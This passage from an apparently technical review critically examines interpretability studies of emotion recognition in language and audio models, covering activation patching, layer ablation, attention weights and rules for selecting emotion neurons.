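The emotion labels rest on Keeman's own judgement. No independent readers checked whether the vignettes convey the intended emotions, and a probe could have learned how one author tends to write about rage or admiration. He acknowledges the lack of independent validation and plans a version with several clinicians.

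### What the patches transferred

To test causation, Keeman patched the residual stream at the end of the prompt, as Tak and colleagues had done. He reports detailed results for three of the models. Between texts with emotion words, patching succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases at the best layer. Between vignettes, it succeeded in 45% to 62.5%, where chance is 12.5%. The published confidence intervals are consistent with 56 pairs, which would be one for each ordered pair of different emotions. The vignette result is evidence against the simplest form of the keyword objection, because neither story contained an emotion word that the patch could transfer.

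Keeman then pasted activations from texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes. When both had the same emotion, patching at the best layer succeeded for seven of eight pairs. When the emotions differed, such as rage pasted into grief, it succeeded for all 17 pairs. He argues that the patch can't be transferring a specific emotion, and thinks it instead transfers a general signal that the content is emotional, which helps the model name the vignette's own emotion.

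This depends on how success is defined. Keeman counts a rage patch as successful if the model answers "grief", the emotion of the vignette. But the caption to his chart of these results defines success as a shift towards the source emotion, "rage". Under that definition, success in all 17 pairs would mean the patch transferred the category every time, the opposite of his conclusion.

The caption's definition better fits what is known about such patches. The best layers were 9 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, 26 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and 26 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, replacing the residual stream from about the middle of the network onwards usually transferred the source story's emotion. Texts that name their emotion should be especially effective sources, which would explain why they outperformed the vignettes.

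If success means that the model named the vignette's own emotion, the result needs a baseline. If the model had already named all 17 correctly before patching, a patch that did nothing would also score 100%. The samples are also small. Seven successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate from 53% to 98%, and 17 out of 17 with a rate as low as 82%. As it stands, this experiment is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

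### How many layers the answer depends on

Keeman also zeroed the output of one sublayer at a time and called a sublayer critical if this lowered accuracy by more than 20%.

| Model (layers) | Critical attention sublayers, with emotion words | Critical attention sublayers, vignettes | Critical feed-forward sublayers, with emotion words | Critical feed-forward sublayers, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
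| Llama 3.2 1B instruct (16) | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base (16) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct (32) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B base (32) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B base (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In Llama 3.2 1B instruct, removing the attention sublayer in layer 9 did more damage than removing any other attention sublayer. It lowered accuracy by 52.5% on the texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Layer 9 is close to the layers that Tak and colleagues had identified. The paper's table lists 12 critical attention sublayers for the vignettes, but one passage gives 13. Replacing outputs with noise gave the same pattern, with somewhat higher counts of critical sublayers.

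Keeman concludes that emotion words let a small model take a shortcut, while vignettes require it to combine information across nearly all its layers. A simpler explanation is that the model is less sure of its answers to the vignettes. Suppose removing any one layer reduces the right emotion's lead by 1.5 logits. No single removal would change the answer to a story where that lead is 4 logits, but every removal would change the answer to a story where it is 1. The second story would then have many more critical layers even though the model processed both the same way. Measuring the change in logits, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for patching, would distinguish the two explanations.

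He also argues that processing changes from concentrated to distributed as models grow, but he interprets the number of critical layers inconsistently. He takes the 1B model's twelve critical layers as a sign of distributed processing, but also describes that model as having a narrow bottleneck at layer 9. For the larger models, he takes the absence of critical layers as a sign of distributed processing. If both many critical layers and none count as "distributed", the number can't be used to tell which models have distributed processing.

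The narrower finding, that larger models depend less on any single layer, is more secure. It is consistent with Tak and colleagues' observation that larger models needed wider patching windows. Part of the reason may be that one layer is 6% of a 16-layer model but only 2.4% of a 42-layer model. Removing the same proportion of layers from each model would be a fairer comparison, and would make it less likely that neighbouring layers compensate for the missing ones.

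Keeman also suggests that larger models rely more on feed-forward sublayers than on attention sublayers. Across both sets of texts, 13 of the 14 critical sublayers in the four larger models are feed-forward, compared with 31 of 53 in the two 1B models. The difference is large, but 8 of the 13 feed-forward sublayers are in one model, Llama 3 8B instruct.

### Where the last token attends

The two studies also looked at attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to what an attention head copies, and reached different conclusions.

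For each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues recorded the three tokens that the last token attended to most, and combined the results over the whole dataset. In the early layers, it attended mainly to syntax. At layer 9 it began attending to emotionally important words in the story, and this continued in the following layers. In the final few layers, the last token attended mostly to itself. Successful attention patches also begin at layer 9, so they took the shift there as further evidence that the middle layers gather emotional information from the story.

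In *Whether, Not Which*, the last token attended most to the marker that opens the text, followed by punctuation, the answers "joy" and "sadness" from the worked examples, and the word "emotions" in the question. Keeman reports the same pattern for all models and both sets of texts. He concludes that the sets differ in what the residual stream contains, not in which tokens the model attends to.

His own chart of individual heads, however, shows that the share of attention on emotion words differs between the two sets. The difference is near zero in early layers and largest in layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, 12 to 18 of Llama 3 8B and 16 to 28 of Gemma 2 9B. The range for the 1B model includes the layers that Tak and colleagues singled out. Some heads may therefore respond to emotion words even though the most-attended tokens overall are the same.

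Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Most heads may attend to the opening marker while a few attend to "knife", so a summary over all heads can show either pattern, depending on how it combines them. The texts also differ, since Tak and colleagues used the full dataset, while Keeman used 80 texts from it and his own much longer vignettes, which spread attention to the story over more words.

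Even complete data on attention weights wouldn't settle where the emotion comes from. Leaving out normalisation, a single head adds the following to the last token $T$:

$$\mathbf{o}_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_{T,s}\,\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{h}_s$$

Here $\alpha_{T,s}$ is the attention weight on token $s$, $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the vector at that token, and the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ determines what the head copies from it. A token's contribution depends on both its weight and its copied vector. If the opening marker has a weight of 0.8 and a copied vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.08. A full stop with a weight of 0.1 and a copied vector of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

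The vector at a token can also hold information from earlier words. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b stores part of a review's sentiment at its commas. If the same happens at the full stops in Keeman's vignettes, a head that attends to punctuation may be collecting the emotional content of a whole sentence. His finding would then agree with Tak and colleagues' account, in which attention gathers emotional information. The layer 9 ablation also suggests this, since removing that attention output did more damage on the vignettes, which have no emotion words to attend to.

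A more direct experiment would block attention from the last token to one group of positions at a time in the middle layers: the words that describe the event, the full stops, or the answers in the worked examples. If blocking the full stops changed the answer from "grief" to something else, but blocking "urn" and "photo" at the same layers did not, the model would have moved the relevant information to the full stops before the last token attended to it.

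## Neurons that respond to particular emotions in text models

Other researchers have looked for emotion in the individual neurons of the feed-forward sublayers. At every token, a neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed output vector to the residual stream, and the sublayer's output is the sum over its neurons (some models also add a constant):

$$m_t^{(l)} = \sum_u n_{u,t}\,\mathbf{w}_u$$

The activation $n_{u,t}$ measures how strongly neuron $u$ responds at token $t$, and $\mathbf{w}_u$ is the neuron's output vector. A neuron is emotion-selective if, by a stated criterion, it is more active or more influential for one emotion than for others. If a small set of neurons were responsible for recognising fear, deleting them should make the model worse at recognising fear but hardly affect how well it recognises joy.

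### A single unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit that seemed to carry most of a network's information about positive and negative sentiment. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text piece by piece and carries one running state along, with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They found the unit when they trained simple classifiers on the network's final state. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews gave those reviews the matching sentiment, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

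The sentiment unit is a good summary of information that many other units also hold. Radford and colleagues took the small difference in accuracy to mean that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in that one unit. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2025) deleted the unit and trained a new classifier on the rest. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank it rose slightly. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these did better on the Treebank than the sentiment unit by itself.

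Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after each deletion, so their results show how much information about sentiment a classifier can still recover from the remaining units. The network itself may rely on the sentiment unit more heavily than those results suggest. Radford and colleagues' writing experiment shows that the unit influences the network's output, but it tests how the network expresses sentiment, not how it infers someone's feelings.

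### Thousands of neurons tied to valence, control or fairness

In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) studied large groups of neurons rather than a single one. They used RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, to answer 27 yes-or-no questions about the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, such as whether a comment expresses remorse. For each emotion, they trained a sequence of 100 vectors to put before the comment in place of a written question, and left the model itself unchanged. Accuracy ranged from 68.0% for realization to 96.4% for gratitude.

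Separately, people rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, resemblance to six facial expressions, and six appraisals, including control, fairness and expectedness. To find the neurons tied to each attribute, Li and colleagues gave RoBERTa each trained question without a comment and recorded the activations of all 36,864 neurons. A neuron ranked high for valence, for example, if emotions with similar valence ratings produced similar activations in it. The researchers then zeroed the top 1,500 to 6,000 neurons for each attribute while the model read comments, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

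For 12 of the 14 attributes, removing the related neurons did significantly more damage than removing random ones. The exceptions were resemblance to a disgusted face and an appraisal of how far the event concerned oneself. The differences were clearest when 4,000 neurons, 11% of the total, were removed. Li and colleagues chart the losses and test their significance, but don't state their size in percentage points. The more an attribute mattered in people's judgments of the similarity between emotions, the more it tended to matter in the model, with an average correlation of 0.47.

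The random comparison makes this better evidence than a simple deletion. But Li and colleagues chose the neurons when the model's input was only a question, so these neurons distinguish which emotion the question asks about. Deleting them could disrupt the model's representation of whether the question is about remorse or gratitude, even if the model can still detect the emotion in the comment. There is also little sign that the neurons are selective. The researchers found no evidence, for any attribute, that the 27 emotions split into strongly and weakly affected groups, although 27 values are too few for a sensitive test.

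### Choosing neurons by how often they are active

Studies of newer chat models have looked for neurons that respond to emotional text itself. *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct using about 294,000 synthetic dialogues. Gemini 1.5 Flash, instructed to convey each emotion vividly, wrote ten dialogues on each of 5,040 topics for each of six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

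Three models then labelled every dialogue. Lee and colleagues say they kept only those where at least three of the four labels, counting the original one, matched the intended emotion. The final counts don't fit this description. Gemini wrote 50,400 dialogues per emotion, but the finished collection has 55,054 labelled happiness and 38,709 labelled surprise, so the researchers must have relabelled some dialogues as well as discarding others.

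To select neurons, they counted the tokens on which neuron $u$ was active, meaning above zero, in the dialogues for emotion $e$. Dividing this count $f_{u,e}$ by the total number of tokens $T_e$ gives a rate. They rescaled each neuron's six rates to add up to 1 and computed the entropy, which is low when the rates are concentrated on few emotions:

$$P_{u,e} = \frac{f_{u,e}}{T_e} \qquad \hat{P}_{u,e} = \frac{P_{u,e}}{\sum_{e'} P_{u,e'}} \qquad H_u = -\sum_{e} \hat{P}_{u,e}\log \hat{P}_{u,e}$$

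The emotion neurons were the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. The highest possible entropy for six emotions is ln 6, or about 1.79.

| Neuron | How often it is active | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% of fear tokens, 0.1% of tokens for each other emotion | 0.82 |
| B | 60% of fear tokens, 30% of tokens for each other emotion | 1.75 |
| C | 10% of anger tokens, 10% of disgust tokens, never otherwise | 0.69 |

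In a dialogue of 100 tokens, neuron B would be active about 60 times if the emotion is fear and 30 times if it isn't, which is a very reliable signal. But the rule scores neuron B as almost unselective because the score doesn't account for how often a neuron is active overall. The rule ranks neuron A higher, although neuron A is almost never active. Neuron C gets the best score of the three, even though its activity doesn't distinguish anger from disgust.

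Neurons like C seem to be common. In the 8B model, Lee and colleagues count 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,629 for fear, 1,598 for disgust, 1,570 for sadness, 1,320 for happiness and 1,070 for surprise. These counts add up to 9,069, but the selected neurons are only 1% of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, or about 4,600, so the average selected neuron must count towards two emotions. The anger and disgust sets overlap by 48%, while the happiness set overlaps with each of them by only 4% to 8%.

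The counts don't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that emotion neurons exist, because a rule that takes the lowest 1% returns the same number of neurons from any model, even one whose neurons don't respond to emotion. Selecting neurons on half of the dialogues and checking their rates on the other half would show whether they really fire more often on dialogues with a particular emotion. With so many dialogues, many of the neurons probably do, but a neuron that fires more often on anger dialogues could be responding to exclamation marks or words like "unacceptable".

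Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, applied nearly the same rule to the same 8B model, using everyday conversations from the DailyDialogue collection. They also searched for neurons that respond to metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. Their printed entropy formula uses the raw rates $P$ instead of the rescaled ones. This may be a notation error, but using the formula as printed would change the results considerably. A neuron active on every token of every emotion would have an entropy of zero and count as perfectly selective. A neuron active on 0.1% of tokens for every emotion would score 0.04 and count as more selective than neuron A, which scores 0.11.

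### Removing the selected neurons

Lee and colleagues masked each emotion's neurons by setting them to zero, then had the model choose one of the six emotion labels for held-out dialogues. In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons lowered accuracy on disgust dialogues from 96.11% to 37.22%. In the 70B model, masking the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise dialogues from 93.17% to 73.83%. But masking the 8B model's happiness neurons hardly changed its accuracy on happiness, and masking its anger neurons slightly improved its accuracy on anger. Masking the 70B model's disgust neurons also hardly changed its accuracy on disgust.

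The drop in accuracy on disgust is too large to attribute to general damage from deleting neurons. The disgust set is only about 0.35% of the 8B model's neurons, and deleting the larger anger set, chosen by the same rule, did not lower accuracy on anger. But the model may have lost the distinction between disgust and anger while keeping most of what it knew about disgust. With the disgust neurons deleted, most of its errors were "anger" answers, and it rarely confused positive emotions with negative ones.

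In the 70B model, Lee and colleagues also increased the masking from 1% to 5%. Accuracy on anger fell by about 2 points at 1% and by 4 to 5 points at the higher settings. Accuracy on surprise fell by more than 20 points at 1% and by 21 or 22 points at the higher settings. The percentage probably refers to the selection rule, which would then select the lowest-entropy 1% to 5% of all neurons. In that case the 1% setting repeats the main experiment, which would explain why the two produce nearly the same losses. Lee and colleagues describe the percentage as a share of the emotion's own neurons, but that would mean that about 50 of the 4,976 surprise neurons caused almost the whole effect.

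Zheng and colleagues got stranger results in the 8B model, where accuracy usually rose when they zeroed the emotion neurons or replaced their activations with the average of the other neurons in the layer. They then designed a third method, adaptive masking, which always lowered accuracy. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and the last column shows a test of adaptive masking on a second dataset, IEMOCAP.

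| Emotion | Set to zero | Replaced by average | Adaptive masking | Adaptive masking, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 | −7.31 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 | −6.83 |
| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 | −10.25 |
| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 | −6.37 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 | −12.39 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 | −11.65 |

### Why accuracy can hold steady or rise

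Zheng and colleagues suggest that zeroing neurons makes alternative pathways in the model more dominant, and that replacing their values with an average leaves enough information for the model to use. Redundancy is plausible, since Donnelly and Roegiest found a good deal of it even in a one-layer network, and compensation between components is a known problem in ablation experiments. Redundancy can explain why a deletion changes nothing, but an 8-point improvement needs a further explanation, because a backup that only replaces what was lost would just restore the original accuracy.

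The deletion may change how readily the model gives a label. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, 100 of them happy, and the model has to pick out the happy ones. It finds 80 and wrongly includes 150 others, so its accuracy is 83%. After a deletion, it labels fewer sentences happy, correctly finding only 50 and wrongly including 50 others. Its accuracy rises to 90%, although it now misses half of the happy sentences. This could happen in Zheng and colleagues' experiment if their accuracy covers sentences without the target emotion as well as those with it.

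Lee and colleagues report accuracy separately for the dialogues of each emotion, which can distort their scores in the opposite way. A model that answers "anger" more often will get more anger dialogues right even if it is no better at recognising anger. For instance, masking the surprise neurons in the 70B model slightly raised accuracy on happiness, the label the model most often gave by mistake in place of surprise. Reporting false alarms along with correct answers would reveal such shifts.

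Deleting neurons also has less effect when they respond to several emotions, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Suppose the logits are 10 for "anger" and 8 for "disgust", and the neurons add 3 to each. Deleting them lowers the logits to 7 and 5, so the model still answers "anger". The anger and disgust neurons overlap by 48%, which may partly explain why deleting the anger neurons did no harm. If the neurons in the example had instead added 3 to "disgust" and 1 to "anger", deleting them would have helped the model on anger and hurt it on disgust. Lee and colleagues point out that two emotions can share many neurons without depending on them equally.

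Emotion neurons can also have other functions. Zheng and colleagues added the average activations of metaphor neurons to emotion neurons and report better recognition of most emotions, especially fear. Their equation applies this step only to neurons in both sets. Some of the neurons that the selection rule finds may therefore respond to vivid language, whichever emotion it conveys.

A further problem is that both studies select neurons by activity, while masking tests their effect. A neuron's effect depends on its output vector as well. If $\mathbf{v}_e$ is the vector that the model's output step uses to compute the logit of label $e$, a neuron's direct contribution to that logit at the last token $T$ is roughly

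$$c_{u,e} = n_{u,T}\,(\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{v}_e)$$

This leaves out normalisation and anything later layers do with the neuron's output. A neuron could be active only in fear dialogues and still contribute nothing to the "fear" logit, because its output vector is at right angles to $\mathbf{v}_{\text{fear}}$. It could also lower that logit, in which case deleting the neuron would raise accuracy on fear. Llama models multiply each activation by a second number that may be negative, so the same neuron can raise the logit on one token and lower it on another while counting as active on both. Ranking neurons by their contribution avoids this mismatch between activity and effect, and another study has done so for emotions that a model expresses.

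### Weakening neurons until accuracy falls

Adaptive masking differs from zeroing in three ways. First, Zheng and colleagues select neurons by the difference between their average activation $A$ on sentences with the target emotion and on other sentences:

$$D_i = \frac{\left|A_{i,\text{target}} - A_{i,\text{non-target}}\right|}{A_{\text{all}}}$$

The method selects the 10% of neurons with the largest values. It is meant to find neurons that are active only for the target emotion, but because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also selects neurons that become less active for that emotion.

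Second, they weaken these neurons instead of silencing them. Each activation shrinks according to the neuron's average activation relative to a maximum, and a coefficient $\alpha$ sets the overall strength:

$$n'_i = n_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{A_i}{A_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Third, they adjust the masking based on how it affects accuracy on a development set. If accuracy has not fallen, they raise $\alpha$ and the selection threshold and test again. They use the test sentences only once, for the final measurement.

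This last step makes the consistent losses much less informative, because the procedure keeps adjusting the mask as long as accuracy holds. Zheng and colleagues present the losses as evidence that the model depends on these neurons, but a random tenth of the network might produce the same losses if the researchers tuned its mask in the same way. The separate test set rules out a mask that works only on the development sentences, and the similar losses on IEMOCAP show that the damage carries over to other conversations, but neither result shows that these neurons are special.

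The formula also casts some doubt on Zheng and colleagues' explanation that gentle weakening avoids triggering backup pathways. As long as $\alpha$ is no greater than 1, the method never removes more of a neuron's activity than zeroing does, yet it does far more damage. They may be right, but the different choice of neurons may be enough to explain the damage, since large differences in activation are a better guide to influence than low entropy, and 10% could be a much larger set than 1%. Zeroing exactly the neurons that the adaptive method weakens would show whether the choice of neurons was responsible, in which case accuracy would fall at least as far, or the gentler masking was, in which case it would rise.

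### Top layers or middle layers

The two studies differ on where emotion neurons are, even in the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues found few in the early layers. The number rose sharply in the middle layers, then fell, and rose slightly near the end. Zheng and colleagues found low values in the first 25 of the 32 layers, then a steep rise to a peak at the top. In the 70B model, Lee and colleagues found emotion neurons from the earliest layers through the middle, with fewer in the upper layers, while Zheng and colleagues found them concentrated at both ends.

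The results may differ because everyday conversations and deliberately vivid dialogues activate different neurons. The missing rescaling in Zheng and colleagues' formula could also explain the discrepancy, as could what each study plots. Zheng and colleagues describe their chart partly in terms of how strongly the neurons are active. Activations often grow towards the top of a network, so a chart of their strength could peak there even if the number of selective neurons didn't. Running both collections of dialogues through one implementation would show which of these factors matters.

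Other work doesn't settle the disagreement. Li and colleagues found neurons tied to the attributes they studied in every layer of RoBERTa. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) studied XLM-R, a multilingual model fine-tuned to classify emotions in English, using texts in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene. The study concentrated on layer 11 of 12 because earlier research had suggested that meaning and emotion emerge in deep layers. Because of this focus, its results can't show that emotion is more prominent there than in other layers. It also uses "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of the hidden state, not units inside a feed-forward sublayer.

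Singh and colleagues report that joy involves many moderately variable units, while sadness involves a few with very high variance, which they interpret as specialised sadness units. However, their charts appear to show how much each unit varies within the texts for one emotion. A reliable sadness unit should respond similarly to most sad texts, so it should have low variance among them but a different average from other texts. They did not test the units by deleting them, and their classifier was fairly weak, with a macro-F1 between 0.35 and 0.44 depending on the language.

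Zheng and colleagues support their account of the top layers with a second masking experiment. Masking the selected neurons in all layers did the most damage, and masking only those in the top layers did more damage than masking only those in the middle or bottom layers. But they also found that most of the neurons are in the top layers, so masking that range removes more of them. In Lee and colleagues' 70B model, masking surprise neurons lowered performance by 4.15 points in the bottom layers, 10.46 in the middle layers and 20.75 in all layers. For disgust, only masking the top layers caused a clear loss, and it was small (1.63 points). Dividing each loss by the number of neurons masked would make the ranges easier to compare.

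Zheng and colleagues' finding about the top layers may be correct without contradicting the patching results, which placed the transfer of emotion in the middle layers. The patching experiments measured when the last token receives information about the emotion from the story. Neuron counts cover every token of a dialogue, and at every token the model is predicting the next word. In an angry dialogue, a neuron near the output may be active because it makes words like "ridiculous" more likely. At the end of the prompt, a similar neuron may promote the label "anger" after attention in the middle layers has gathered the evidence. Deleting that neuron would then stop the model from naming an emotion it had already inferred.

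To test this division of labour, a researcher could use the same stories but have the model answer with an emotion word in one condition and a letter in the other. The letters' meanings would change between prompts, so "A" might stand for fear in one and joy in the next. If the top-layer neurons only promote label words, deleting them should lower accuracy for words and leave it largely intact for letters, while deleting attention outputs in the middle layers should lower accuracy for both. If deleting the neurons lowered accuracy equally in both conditions, the interpretation would be less certain, because the model might choose the word "fear" internally before looking up its letter. Asking a question that requires no emotion word, such as whether the writer would want to leave the room, would help resolve that uncertainty.

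A second experiment could test whether the two stages are connected. The researcher would delete the attention output in the middle layers, which should make the model answer wrongly, and then restore only the top-layer neurons to their activations from the intact run. If the model answered "fear" again, those neurons would be enough to carry the result of the earlier attention to the output. As a control, restoring the same number of other neurons in the top layers should not bring back that answer.

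### What to compare the selected neurons with

Li and colleagues compared their neurons with random sets of the same size, but Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison. Matching the size is not enough, because a random neuron may be nearly inactive on the test texts, and zeroing it would then change almost nothing. For a fair comparison, the random set should also have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. Its neurons should be about as active on the same texts and have output vectors of similar length, so that deleting either set removes about the same amount from the residual stream.

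A single random set could be unusually harmless or harmful, so the researcher has to draw many. If $R$ random sets lower accuracy by $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_R$ and the selected neurons lower it by $\Delta_{\text{sel}}$, the probability of a loss at least this large by chance is about

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : \Delta_r \geq \Delta_{\text{sel}}\}}{R + 1}$$

If none of 999 random sets of neurons does as much damage as the selected neurons, $p$ is 0.001. Any tuning has to be the same for the selected neurons and the random sets. For adaptive masking, each random set would go through the same rounds of adjustment, with the same limits on mask strength.

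Random neurons can't rule out that the selected ones matter for language understanding in general. For that, the researcher could shuffle the emotion labels of the dialogues and repeat the whole selection, which would give neurons that satisfy the entropy rule by accident, or select neurons for a property such as topic. The effect on other emotions matters too. If $\Delta_{e,k}$ is the loss on emotion $k$ after deleting the neurons for $e$, a simple score for selectivity among six emotions is

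$$S_e = \Delta_{e,e} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k \neq e} \Delta_{e,k}$$

A loss of 10 points on every emotion gives a score of 0, and a loss of 10 points on fear alone gives a score of 10 for the fear neurons.

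## Emotion neurons and pathways in speech and image models

Research on speech models has used a comparison much like this selectivity score. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for emotion-selective neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, three open models that accept recorded speech and answer in text. In each model, an audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a 28-layer language model processes these together with the written question. They studied neurons in the language model's feed-forward sublayers.

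The clips came from IEMOCAP (scenes performed by actors), MELD (dialogue from the television series *Friends*) and MSP-Podcast. For each clip, the model chose one of five emotions by giving its number. Zhao and colleagues reshuffled the numbers for every clip, so a neuron that only promotes the answer "1" can't be mistaken for an anger neuron.

### Four rules for choosing neurons

The researchers first ran clips that the model labelled correctly and recorded $P_{u,e}$, the share of tokens on which neuron $u$ was active in clips of emotion $e$. All four rules use these shares. The entropy rule is the one that Lee and colleagues applied to text models, except that it assigns each neuron to the single emotion for which it is active most often. The other three are:

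$$\text{frequency}_{u,e} = P_{u,e}$$

$$\text{mean deviation}_{u,e} = \Big|P_{u,e} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{e'}P_{u,e'}\Big|$$

$$\text{contrast}_{u,e} = P_{u,e} - \max_{e'\neq e}P_{u,e'} \quad\text{(or 0 if this is negative)}$$

These three select neurons with high values, whereas the entropy rule selects those with low ones. Mean deviation also uses only how often a neuron is active, although the paper's name for it, "mean activation difference", suggests that it measures how strongly the neuron responds.

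The following invented neurons show how far the rules can disagree about which is the best anger neuron.

| Neuron | Share of tokens on which it is active | Frequency | Entropy | Mean deviation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anger 90%, others 88% | **0.90** | 1.61 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 2 | anger 2%, others 0.1% | 0.02 | **0.68** | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 3 | anger 60%, others 30% | 0.60 | 1.56 | 0.24 | **0.30** |
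| 4 | anger 60%, sadness 58%, others 10% | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| 5 | anger 10%, others 50% | 0.10 | 1.51 | **0.32** | 0 |

The frequency rule picks neuron 1, which is always active, and the entropy rule picks neuron 2, which is rarely active. Mean deviation ranks neuron 4 above neuron 3 because it compares anger with the average of all five emotions, while contrast compares anger with its closest competitor and ranks neuron 3 far above neuron 4. Mean deviation also gives its highest score to neuron 5, which is less active for anger than for any other emotion, so deleting it might well help the model recognise anger.

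### Comparing the self-effect with the cross-effect

For each emotion, every rule selected 0.5% of the neurons. The researchers set these to zero and tested the model on new clips of all five emotions, which gives a grid of 25 results. If $\delta_{e,k}$ is the change in accuracy on emotion $k$ after deleting the neurons for $e$, the two averages are

$$\text{self-effect} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_e \delta_{e,e} \qquad \text{cross-effect} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_e\sum_{k\neq e}\delta_{e,k}$$

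Neurons that matter for only one emotion should have a large negative self-effect and a cross-effect near zero. The table gives both effects in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-Omni: self, cross | Kimi-Audio: self, cross | Audio Flamingo 3: self, cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −7.62, −7.33 | +0.27, −0.55 | −34.62, −35.30 |
| Entropy | +1.04, +0.04 | −0.81, −0.92 | −6.49, −1.88 |
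| Mean deviation | −13.09, +0.19 | −13.63, −1.27 | −15.17, −1.96 |
| Contrast | −13.50, +1.75 | −11.65, +0.44 | −14.63, +0.70 |
| Random neurons | +0.32 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

The frequency rule in Audio Flamingo 3 shows most clearly why measuring the cross-effect is useful. Deleting the neurons most often active for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by almost 35 points, to about the level of guessing. Accuracy on the other emotions fell just as far, so the model needs these neurons for the task in general. The self-effect alone would have made them look strongly emotion-specific, even in comparison with random neurons, because Zhao and colleagues didn't match the random sets to the selected neurons for activity.

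Masking neurons selected by mean deviation or contrast lowered accuracy almost only for the intended emotion. The drop was roughly a third to a half of the models' accuracy above chance. Masking neurons selected by entropy had little selective effect in two of the three models, which may help explain the erratic masking results in text models, where researchers also selected neurons by entropy. Masking larger sets of neurons lowered accuracy further for the intended emotion, but also for the others.

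### A lost ability or a change of habit

Contrast has slightly positive cross-effects in all three models, so deleting the neurons for one emotion improved recognition of the rest. As in the text models, the deletion may simply have made the model less ready to give one label. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the average change over all five emotions is

$$\frac{-13.50 + 4\times 1.75}{5} = -1.3$$

The same calculation gives −2.0 for Kimi-Audio and −2.4 for Audio Flamingo 3. The models lost little accuracy overall, which fits such a shift. But a model that could no longer detect anger would also answer "anger" less often, so the averages are consistent with both explanations.

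Amplifying the contrast neurons seems to make the model favour one answer, as the paper says, without making it better at recognising emotion. When the researchers multiplied these neurons' activations by a factor above 1, accuracy on the intended emotion rose by 2.73 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 1.94 in Kimi-Audio and 3.35 in Audio Flamingo 3. Accuracy on the other emotions fell by 0.60, 0.84 and 0.72. (The paper prints 0.39 for Kimi-Audio, but this doesn't fit its other figures and seems to come from a missing minus sign.) Across all five emotions, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

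Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve recognition without specifying the emotion in advance. They amplified the neurons for the model's own first answer, the neurons for several emotions in proportion to their current activity, or all the emotion neurons at once. Averaged over the datasets, the best of these methods improved recognition by about 1 point in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, and none reliably helped Kimi-Audio.

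### Layers, datasets and languages

The selected neurons cluster in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22, and are scarce in layers 15 to 18. Layers 15 to 18, at a relative depth of 0.54 to 0.64, are close to where patching transferred emotions in text models. As in text models, the neuron counts and the patching results can both be true, because the counts also cover earlier tokens. At the tokens of the recording, a neuron in layer 0 can respond to anything the audio encoder supplies, perhaps a raised voice, well before the model produces an answer.

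To test whether the neurons depend on one set of recordings, the researchers selected them on one dataset and deleted them during a test on another, using Qwen2.5-Omni and the contrast rule. Recognition of an emotion found in both datasets still tended to fall most when that emotion's own neurons were deleted, though the effect was weaker for some pairs of datasets. The effect was least stable for neutral speech, which is plausible if a model recognises neutral speech mainly by finding no sign of any emotion.

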